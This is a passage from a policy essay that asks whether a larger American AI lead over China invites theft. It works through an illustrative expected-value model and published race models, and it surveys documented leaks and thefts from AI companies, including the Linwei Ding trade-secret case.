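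It is also unclear whether a large lead makes China more willing to talk. Anthropic thinks the prospects for cooperation on safety are best when the US is far ahead. But NDTV describes the American lead as comfortable in May 2024, when the two governments held their first talks on AI, and as narrower by September 2026. That September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. This is only one case, and frightening incidents that summer may explain the hotline effort better than the size of the lead does.

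Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, told NDTV that China wants the US to lift export controls and other "containment measures" if it is to cooperate on AI. Amodei thinks those controls will eventually lead China to negotiate. If Jiang is right about Beijing's position, the US would have to give up part of its lead to get the talks that Amodei expects the lead to make possible.

### Why a small lead is no refuge

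A country that let its lead shrink would still face espionage. In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese companies continue distilling American models while only a few months behind, and Chinese military hackers get into more of the infrastructure that Americans depend on. A close rival may have a stronger motive for some thefts. Stealing a method worth two months of progress would put a country that is one month behind into the lead, but would leave a country that is 18 months behind still 16 months behind.

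On this view, falling behind would be worse. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had it before anyone else and could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic expects armies to deploy new abilities like this within weeks. If America fell behind, it would have fewer AI secrets worth stealing, but Chinese hackers would have better tools for stealing its other secrets. Amodei fears that China could eventually dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

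Bauschard calls this last step incomplete. A country can lead in hacking and trail in robotics, and a better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and trained engineers. He thinks the important question is whether one side can do something specific that its rival can't counter, such as disabling the rival's weapons with a cyberattack. Chhabra's testimony partly supports him. Chhabra says China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's, with over 200 times the shipbuilding capacity. But he thinks this makes American leadership in AI more important, because China might be better able to turn equally good models into military power.

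These arguments give the US strong reasons to avoid falling behind, but much weaker reasons to prefer a two-year lead to a seven-month one, since the US would get a model like Mythos first in either case. The case for the larger lead depends on how the US would use the extra time and whether it could keep its models and methods from leaking to China.

### Lock down the labs first

In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that an American lead would be worth very little without much stronger security. He thought American labs were so easy to steal from that they would lose their lead to China before they could use it. If they could keep it, he thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety. The leader could, for instance, spend an extra six months on alignment at the most dangerous stage. With a lead of only one or two months, he expected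 a frantic arms race with no room for safety.

Some people objected that tight security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner answered that a country is better off advancing at 90% of its former speed and keeping the results than advancing at full speed and losing everything. But a 10% slowdown could put a single company behind its domestic competitors, so he wanted the government to help impose security on all the labs. He also wanted work on security to start years before the most dangerous models existed. Otherwise a lab might get close to superintelligence without the means to protect it, and have to either press on unprotected or risk its lead by delaying to build defences. Anthropic's six-week delay is a mild version of the second option.

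Aschenbrenner thought secrecy could work. He argued that only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a breakthrough, and that trading firms protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. His historical example is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about his measurements of graphite, a material that can help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The next year a German physicist measured it wrongly, had no published result to check against, and concluded that graphite would not work. By Aschenbrenner's account, this led the German project to take an approach that doomed it.

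The dates for several of his predictions have now passed, including one from June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders can't check this directly, because a successful theft may stay secret for years. Important knowledge did reach China in that period. For example, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, but that doesn't establish a leak, since labs can also rebuild an advance once they know it is possible.

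Aschenbrenner also predicted that within a couple of years the best American models would pull far ahead of both foreign and open-weight ones, unless the secrets leaked. They haven't, and he could argue that leaks are the reason. However, distillation explains much of the small gap without any theft of secrets, and ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be only a little over a year without any help from American work. He seems to have overestimated how far good security alone would extend the lead, though his point that a lead has to be defended doesn't depend on that estimate.

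### Spending the lead on speed

A leading country might also use its advantage to go faster. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, treated the small size of the US lead as a reason for speed, and 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts". Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, no lead, even one of 24 months, is large enough for the US to give up any of it by slowing down.

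Amodei says Anthropic can do more to pull other companies towards safe practices when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi objects that racing to superintelligence to set a good example makes others race too, and thinks Anthropic's example is still badly inadequate. But he agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports the three export-control bills Amodei wants Congress to pass.

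Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of its several-month lead over competitors as a result. But according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays a report by Axios, the company's revised policy is to hold back dangerous AI only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". This fits the argument that a lead gives developers room to be careful. It also means that a close competitor, which might well be American, could end Anthropic's caution.

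A national lead doesn't give any one company much time if domestic rivals are close behind. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An American lab that paused for a year to work on safety would fall behind another American lab long before a Chinese one caught up. His plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, though some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government help. Without it, competition among American companies could use up even a two-year lead over China.

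AI companies also profit from policies that preserve the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI risk losing customers to Chinese models, often because those models are much cheaper. Kumari cites a measurement firm's finding that some of them could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracked at a fifth of the cost of American models. Chip controls and laws against distillation would hold these competitors back. A centre at Fudan University describes Anthropic's talk of safety as a narrative that strengthens its market position. Investors didn't seem to mind the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index was adding it.

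Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims about Chinese labs against other sources, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Some of the company's choices have probably cost it money, such as refusing to sell to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

Chinese officials and state media describe the American effort to stay ahead as an attempt to hold their country back. Beijing has dismissed the accusations of distillation as groundless, accused Washington of a "double standard" and promised to retaliate against further measures. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state newspaper *Global Times* wrote that Amodei's plan was meant to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and shut China out of global AI governance. Beijing has its own reasons to say this, but Amodei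 does want the widest possible lead and wants to use it to get China to accept limits. If Chinese leaders believe this account, they may treat his offers of cooperation on safety as part of the same campaign.

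## Where the two views part: a simple model of theft from a leader

A simple model with one leader and one rival shows where the two views disagree. Its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in it, so the model can show which facts would settle the dispute but can't establish them.

Let *g* be the lead in months and *v* the value of one month of progress to the rival, so that the whole lead is worth *v* × *g* to it. The rival's chance of pulling off a theft is *p*, counting all the attempts it makes. A thief may lack the chips or the experience to use everything it takes, so *u* is the share it can use, from 0 to 1. *C* is what the theft costs the rival, including any punishment. The rival can expect to gain *p* × *u* × *v* × *g*, so theft pays when

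*p* × *u* × *v* × *g* > *C*

A successful theft moves the rival forward by *u* × *g* months, and a failed one changes nothing. On average, the leader keeps a lead of

*g* × (1 − *p* × *u*)

Both views can be right so far. People who warn that a lead makes a country a target are talking about the inequality, because a larger *g* makes theft more likely to be worthwhile. But a larger *g* also increases what the leader keeps, as long as *p* and *u* stay the same, and that is what people who want a larger lead are talking about.

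### A bigger target that is still further ahead

In Case 1, the rival has a 30% chance of success and can use half of what it steals. Each month of lead is worth $1 billion to the rival, and the theft costs $1 billion. Before that cost, its expected gain is $150 million per month of lead, so theft pays once the lead is longer than 6.7 months.

A rival six months behind would not attempt the theft, since it would cost $1 billion and gain $900 million on average. A rival 12 months behind would attempt it, since it could expect to gain $1.8 billion. But the 12-month leader would keep a lead of 10.2 months on average, and six months even if the theft succeeded. It is therefore a bigger target than the six-month leader, but still further ahead on average.

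The exception is a lead just long enough to make theft worthwhile. If a leader extended its lead from 6.6 months to seven, its rival would start trying to steal from it, and its average lead would fall to just under six months. It would need to extend its lead to about 7.8 months to bring the average back to 6.6. A small increase could therefore leave a country worse off, even though a large one would help. Real rivals don't go from no spying to full effort in one step, as they do in the model, so the drop would probably be gentler.

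Much depends on what theft costs the rival. If the leader could double that cost to $2 billion, perhaps by punishing the rival's companies, theft wouldn't pay until the lead reached 13.3 months. But a government that already employs hackers may pay very little to have them attack one more target. If theft cost only $100 million, it would pay at any lead longer than about three weeks, so the rival would attack both a six-month leader and a 12-month leader. Each would keep 85% of its lead on average, so the longer lead would be better.

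### When widening the lead backfires

A longer lead can leave the leader worse off if the rival tries much harder as the gap grows. In Case 2, the rival can use 90% of what it steals. Its chance of success is 30% when it is six months behind, but rises to 90% when it is 12 months behind because it puts far more people and money into stealing. If the rival attacks in either case, the leader keeps an average of 4.4 months of a six-month lead but only 2.3 months of a 12-month lead.

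| | Original lead | Rival's chance of success | Share it can use | Lead after a successful theft | Average lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 6 months | no attack | – | – | 6 months |
| Case 1 | 12 months | 30% | 50% | 6 months | 10.2 months |
| Case 2 | 6 months | 30% | 90% | 0.6 months | 4.4 months |
| Case 2 | 12 months | 90% | 90% | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |

A general rule follows from combining *p* and *u* into *q* = *p* × *u*, the fraction of its lead that the leader can expect to lose. The leader keeps *g* × (1 − *q*). If it adds a month to its lead, it keeps 1 − *q* of that month. But if the extra month also makes the rival try harder, the leader loses a larger fraction of all the months it already had. That costs it *g* × *q*′, where *q*′ is the rise in *q* for each extra month. Widening the lead backfires when the loss is greater than the gain, which happens when

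*q* + *g* × *q*′ > 1

Suppose the rival's chance of success in Case 2 rises by ten percentage points for each month of lead between six and 12. The left-hand side then passes 1 at a lead of about seven months, where the leader keeps 4.5 months on average. That is the most it can keep, and a longer lead leaves it with less. The numbers are invented, so it is a coincidence that seven months is also the average American lead.

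If *q* doesn't change with the lead, this condition can't hold, because *q* is never more than 1. If *q* rises with the lead, how much it has to rise depends on how much of the lead the leader already expects to lose. For a leader that expects to lose 15%, making the lead 1% longer backfires only if it raises *q* by more than 5.7% of its current value. For a leader that expects to lose half, a rise of more than 1% is enough, and for one that expects to lose 80%, a rise of more than 0.25%. The warning against a larger lead is therefore much more plausible for a country whose labs are easy to rob.

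Case 2 also requires a very large increase in spying. If each attempt has a separate 10% chance of success, a rival needs three or four attempts for a 30% chance overall and about 22 for a 90% chance. Attempts would therefore have to rise more than sixfold when the lead only doubles. If attempts also doubled, the rival's chance would be 51%, and the 12-month leader would keep 6.5 months, compared with 4.4 for the six-month leader. The two leaders would keep equal leads if attempts rose about 3.4-fold. A frightened government might increase its spying that much, but a slightly more valuable target would not be enough to make it do so.

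The model assumes that a thief can't gain more than the lead it steals. Aschenbrenner's worry about a stolen AI system that does AI research is, in effect, that it could. Then *u* would be greater than 1, a theft would put the rival ahead, and a longer lead could make the leader's position worse even if spying didn't increase.

### Harm that a lead in months leaves out

Let *H* be the cost of the harm that a rival or criminals could do with a stolen model, and *w* the value of a month's lead to the leader. The leader's position is then worth

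*w* × *g* × (1 − *p* × *u*) − *p* × *H*

The harm depends on *p* alone because a thief that learns nothing about building better models may still be able to run the one it took. If a month is worth $1 billion to the leader in Case 1, the 12-month lead is worth $10.2 billion minus 30% of *H*. Nobody attacks a leader that is six months ahead, so the six-month lead is worth $6 billion. The longer lead is better unless the harm from a theft would exceed $14 billion.

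Whether a longer lead increases the harm depends on how the leader got it. If the US develops models faster, the model that could be stolen from it is more dangerous. If it slows China down instead, for example with chip controls, its own models are no more dangerous to lose than before, and the models China builds itself, which it can also misuse, are weaker than they would have been.

### Published models of AI races

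The best-known formal models of AI races are about safety, specifically how many precautions competitors will skip to win. Four of them bear directly on the size of a lead, but a rival cannot steal technology in any of the four.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

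Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d* to overtake it, and that would be its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can raise its safety until these two are equal, at *s* = *d*/*e*. If its lead is larger than the enmity, it can take every precaution.

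This supports the view that a lead gives a country room to be careful. It also suggests that a theft would make the leader less careful, in addition to reducing its lead. At maximum enmity, a leader ahead by 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.8 and run a 20% risk of disaster. If a theft halved its lead before it made that choice, it would run a 60% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information often makes a race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

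Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model, so the weaker state sometimes wins. In their version, races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more likely to decide them. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if those capabilities are far apart and drastically cut safety if they are close. Being able to see them makes the race safer than secrecy does, except when a small advantage is very likely to decide it.

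This is the only one of the four models in which espionage has any role, and the role is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention it as one reason why states might know each other's capabilities. In their model, spies can report how wide the gap is but don't steal anything that would narrow it. Real spies may do both. Learning that the gap is wide might persuade a rival to stop competing, while stealing an AI model could bring the rival close enough to start again.

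What people believe about the size of a gap can matter as much as its actual size. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that they would have hundreds as early as 1959. The US rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the US learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A rival deciding whether to steal AI also has to rely on its own estimate of the lead, so boasting about an unreleased model could attract thieves even if the model was only slightly ahead.

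The models so far suggest that a wide gap is safer, at least when everyone can see it. The result is more mixed in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the strongest technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster would hurt both states.

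If the leader and follower are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology gives it little chance of winning, the follower holds back and a gap is safer than a tie. If they are very hostile and the follower's technology might just be good enough to win, the follower gambles and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The paper compares this to a running race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning and don't want to be caught cheating, while those far behind give up. A runner is more likely to cheat when far enough behind to lose an honest race but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

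This model doesn't include spying, but it suggests that a partly successful theft could be especially dangerous. A follower that steals weights without having enough chips, or methods without the experience to apply them, might go from having no hope of catching up to having just enough to gamble.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when a state that is far behind would drop out of the race. In each period, every state decides whether to pay for research. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and one of them will be a breakthrough that ends the race. If ordinary discoveries are worth too little to justify the research by themselves, a state that falls far enough behind stops, because it has almost no chance of reaching the breakthrough first. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect".

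If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, however, the follower keeps racing no matter how far behind it is. The leader may still be able to persuade it to stop by sharing some older technology, but sometimes only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the two sides can make a deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the follower prefers to race. If it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the follower enough to share anything.

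AI looks more like a technology whose ordinary advances earn money. Chinese companies already sell models that trail the frontier by months, so China would probably continue its research even if the gap grew much wider. In this model, knowledge spreads only when the leader shares it. If theft were possible, a follower that had given up research might still steal, since stealing a discovery can be much cheaper than making it. The leader would also have less to bargain with, because a rival has little reason to promise restraint in return for technology it can steal.

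A newer model, in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, covers sabotage. In this model, the US and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The prospect of sudden breakthroughs or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. A rival with too few chips or too little experience to benefit from theft might still turn to sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to be able to use what it attacks. The theft model leaves out sabotage.

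### Does better security encourage racing?

Better security lowers the thief's chance of success, but it could also make the race fiercer. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan considers what would happen if nobody could steal a trained model. The first country or company to build human-level AI could then dominate everyone else, so countries and companies would have a huge incentive to race. At present some governments could probably steal such a model, which makes winning less valuable. Each improvement in security takes away some potential thieves and makes racing more attractive.

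*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one speeds up, the other's chance of coming first is *x*, which is less than half. If either speeds up, both countries suffer a loss because the technology is more dangerous. Each country does best to speed up, whatever the other does, when (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than that loss.

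Abraham and colleagues leave theft out of their model, but it would raise *B*, because the loser could take some of what the winner had built. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and the cost is 10. Speeding up then gains a country 16, which is more than the cost, so both race. If theft raised *B* to 60, the gain would fall to 8, which is less than the cost, and both could keep to the normal pace. Better security would lower *B* again and restart the race. Even with theft, though, restraint would be fragile, because a country that expected its rival to speed up would still do better to do the same.

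One weakness of the argument is that the prospect of theft can restrain a leader only if the leader expects it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people acted out an AI race, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. It often surprised its victims near the end, when they realised that everything they had achieved might count for nothing. These were only games, but the players evidently hadn't held back for fear of theft.

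A leader that does expect theft may also hurry. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other, a country with a temporary advantage would take more risks to exploit it. The loss of secrecy would also turn followers that had no chance into serious competitors, which could greatly increase the danger. A leader with good security can at least slow down without having its best model stolen by a rival.

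The size of the effect also depends on how much a country gains by winning the race. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, the difference between *A* and *B* would be modest, and security would add little to the incentive to race.

Jordan is probably right that secure models make winning more valuable, but that is a weak reason to leave models poorly protected. Companies are already racing despite known security gaps, and much of what they are racing for is customer revenue, which they earn even if a foreign government has a copy of the model.

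### Four disputed facts

The theft model leaves four facts in dispute, one of which is whether theft attempts increase as the lead grows. If a rival spies equally hard whatever the size of the lead, or its attempts grow only in proportion to the lead, a longer lead is nearly always better in these examples. The warning against a longer lead holds only if attempts grow much faster than the lead, and respond to its size rather than to who has the best model.

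It is also unclear how much of what it steals a rival can use. In Case 2, the 12-month leader faces a 90% chance of theft. If the rival could use only 30% of what it stole, the leader would still keep a lead of 8.8 months on average. The longer lead remains better as long as the rival can use less than about 70%. That share may also fall as the gap grows, which would partly protect a long lead.

People also disagree about whether leaders can protect themselves. Leaders don't need perfect security. In Case 2, the 12-month lead would be better than the six-month one if the leader held the rival's chance of success below about 70%. That chance might even fall as the lead grew, if the leader spent its extra time and money on security rather than speed.

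Finally, better models may attract more misuse. Some of it would come from thieves, and better security would reduce that part. The rest would come through ordinary accounts and doesn't depend on *p*, so even a country whose models couldn't be stolen would have to weigh that harm against the benefits of its lead.

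## What the record of theft from AI companies shows

One way to test whether a longer lead attracts much more theft is to look at what AI companies have lost. The public record since 2022 contains only a handful of serious cases. Most were caused by employees, criminals, hobbyists or careless companies, and few resemble the state espionage that worries both sides of the debate.

### Model weights that got out

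Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, even though closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and would interest anyone from amateur hackers to governments. No confirmed case seems to have become public since. The finding holds for frontier models, but an episode from 2022 suggests it is too broad as worded.

In November 2022 Anlatan, the developer of the story and picture generator NovelAI, asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a user's pages. Anlatan (2022) wrote that it had caught this user distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and it listed 23 copies of the pages under other people's names. The pages linked to leaked software and included code from a private repository that the user had no permission to open. Anlatan didn't name whoever took the files, but it swore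 under penalty of perjury that its notice was accurate, so this looks like a publicly documented theft of a model, though not of a frontier one.

Meta lost control of its first Llama model in 2023, apparently without a break-in. It had offered the model only to approved researchers, but the full model was online within days. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes a letter in which the two senators complained that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". They thought Meta's vetting of the researchers had been minimal.

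The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model that came close to GPT-4, then the best in the world, on at least one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mensch didn't seem very upset, and commented under the files that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

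The public knows about these three cases because somebody put the files online. A spy agency would have kept its copy secret. The absence of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is therefore good evidence that hobbyists, who tend to publish what they take, haven't stolen any, but much weaker evidence that governments haven't. A public leak also gives little advantage to any one rival, since every country gets the model on the same day.

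### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved information about hardware and software, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, which companies need to train large models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what he took: details of Google's own AI chips and of its systems built on graphics chips, the software that lets the chips communicate and share work, and the design of a custom network card.

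The Wire China, which followed the trial, gives a fuller account. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential documents to a personal account that month. Rongshu offered him the job in June at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted but stayed at Google. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for linking AI chips together. By the end of 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

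Google could have caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there, and Google didn't notice that his laptop was overseas.

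Ding was caught because he advertised his skills at an investors' event in Beijing that November. He told the audience that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms as large as Google's and that he was one of them. A slide promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Somebody told Google about the talk at the end of December, about 19 months after the copying began. FBI agents searched his house on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing, so he might have got away if he had not given the talk.

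A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended when he took the secrets, between May 2022 and April 2023, but much of the evidence tying him to the Chinese state came from later in 2023. That November a state-owned company in Shanghai discussed investing 10 million yuan in Zhisuan, and around December he applied to a government programme for recruiting talent from abroad.

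Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, calling his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

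In October the US State Department also imposed sanctions on companies tied to Ding, including Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, which it said had provided Zhisuan's early funding. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. The Wire China writes that Ding signed an investment agreement giving MiraclePlus 7% of the company, which could be consistent with the denial if the money never arrived.

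It is unclear how much China gained from all this, and it may have been very little. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, although he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he resigned. An expert witness hired by the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

According to The Wire China, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents by July 2022, including 55 of the 105 trade secrets in the case. The US introduced its broad controls on AI chips that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so neither the controls nor the race that ChatGPT set off can explain why he started. He had been talking to a recruiter since 2020 and wanted a better career than he had at Google.

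American progress did make Ding's knowledge more valuable after he began copying. In January 2023 Rongshu's chairman wrote to him that the path to human-level AI was open and that it was time to build a team. Within weeks the two were planning a supercomputer for training language models, and Ding kept copying until April. This supports part of the argument that a better model is more worth stealing. But the chairman was excited because ChatGPT worked, and he would presumably have been just as excited if a Chinese lab had been only a month behind it.

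### Break-ins, contractors and mistakes

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and nobody has said publicly whether the stolen details included any algorithmic secrets. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to the company to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, warned its board that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

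In April 2026, intruders used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission but did not take it. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that some members of a private online chat group got access on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, although only selected companies were supposed to have it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (techyes), relaying Bloomberg, attributes their access to inside knowledge and a lucky guess about where the model was hosted. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data.

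The group kept using Mythos, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and Anthropic began investigating. One security expert told Fortune that if a random chat group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". The worry is reasonable, since a government has more patience and better hackers than a chat group, but it is still a guess, and nobody has produced evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

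The chat group wanted Mythos because the public couldn't have it. That fits Lohn's point that withholding a model gives outsiders a reason to steal it. The case doesn't support the claim that a longer national lead attracts theft, because the group would have been just as curious if the best Chinese model had been nearly as good.

AI companies also leak information by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Miller adds that the code was exposed for about three hours and that Mythos had first become known because Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. In April OpenAI briefly showed some of its customers a menu of unreleased models, and a few developers tried one before it disappeared.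 None of these leaks released any model weights, but the Claude Code leak showed competitors how one of Anthropic's products worked.

In July 2026, three researchers reached OpenAI's code repository but not its model weights. An intruder with the same access could steal algorithmic secrets without obtaining the weights.

The criminals who broke into Fireworks in October 2026 wanted money. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators hired by the company blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group, which took account and billing information and credentials for other systems. Later that month, intruders entered through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and accessed internal data, invoices and AI datasets. Fireworks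 notified the affected customers. One of them, the software company Notion, cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its data from Fireworks' systems.

Greig also describes a growing trade in stolen access to AI models. Criminals take over a company's account with an AI provider and sell access to others, while the company gets the bill. In some cases Google's investigators saw more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a day, and some victims lost up to $1 million before they shut the thieves out. This trade depends on frontier models being expensive to use, so it would exist whether all of them were American or half were Chinese.

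| Company and date | What got out | Who was responsible | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | A model and code | Unknown | Copies spread online |
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs | An employee with a start-up in China | A tip from outside |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | A hacker, by OpenAI's account a private individual | A newspaper report in 2024 |
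| Meta, 2023 | Weights of the first Llama model | Unknown | Copies spread online |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an old model | A customer's employee | The model appeared online |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | Anthropic, by mistake | The code was publicly accessible |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos, but not its weights | A chat group that included a contractor's worker | Press reports |
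| Fireworks, October 2026 | Customer data, credentials and datasets | Criminals | The company's own notices |

### Spies, criminals and people who want a better job

No one has established that a foreign government ordered the theft in any of the cases in the table. Prosecutors came closest with Ding, but the judge found their evidence insufficient. Governments do still spy on leading AI companies. Bengio and colleagues mention that hackers infiltrated Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft blamed Russian state hackers for one such intrusion, which it disclosed in January 2024, and said they had at first been looking for what the company knew about them. That espionage wasn't aimed at AI, and it didn't come from the country closest behind in AI.

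Personal gain explains several cases better than geopolitics does. Anthony Levandowski, who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, stole confidential files about them and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Like Ding, he took Google's secrets on his way to a new venture, but his was in California, so the theft had no effect on any national lead.

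Private theft is hard to separate from state theft in China's case. A Chinese start-up that builds supercomputers will naturally look for customers among state-owned companies, and Zhisuan's list of prospects included several. The founder might care only about getting rich and still strengthen his government. His motive makes no difference to the size of the lead, because American secrets would reach China either way.

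The thief's motive helps predict whether a longer lead would attract more theft. A government that feared domination might spy much more as it fell further behind. An engineer who wants to found a company responds to salaries, investors and the chance of getting caught, though a wider gap could still make his knowledge worth more to a Chinese investor. Criminals who steal billing data and people who want to show off a secret model have no reason to care about the gap.

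Ding faced up to ten years in prison for each count of trade-secret theft and received less than one. A year in prison and the loss of a career would put off many engineers, but it does almost no harm to a government that recruits one. The October sanctions are meant to penalize the companies that stood to gain from the theft, which would raise *C* in the simple model.

### The same problem in chips

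The chip industry has a longer history of such thefts, and some of its leaders are years ahead of their Chinese rivals. TSMC of Taiwan makes the most advanced processors, and Samsung of South Korea has long been among the leaders in memory chips. Insiders at both companies have been accused of taking trade secrets, as have insiders at ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. ASML said in early 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. That June, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive, who denied the accusation, with taking factory designs to build a copy of a Samsung plant in China.

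In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over secrets from its newest manufacturing process. One of the three had left to work for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier that hoped to sell TSMC more equipment. So even a theft from the world's most strategically important chipmaker can be about a sales contract between companies in friendly countries.

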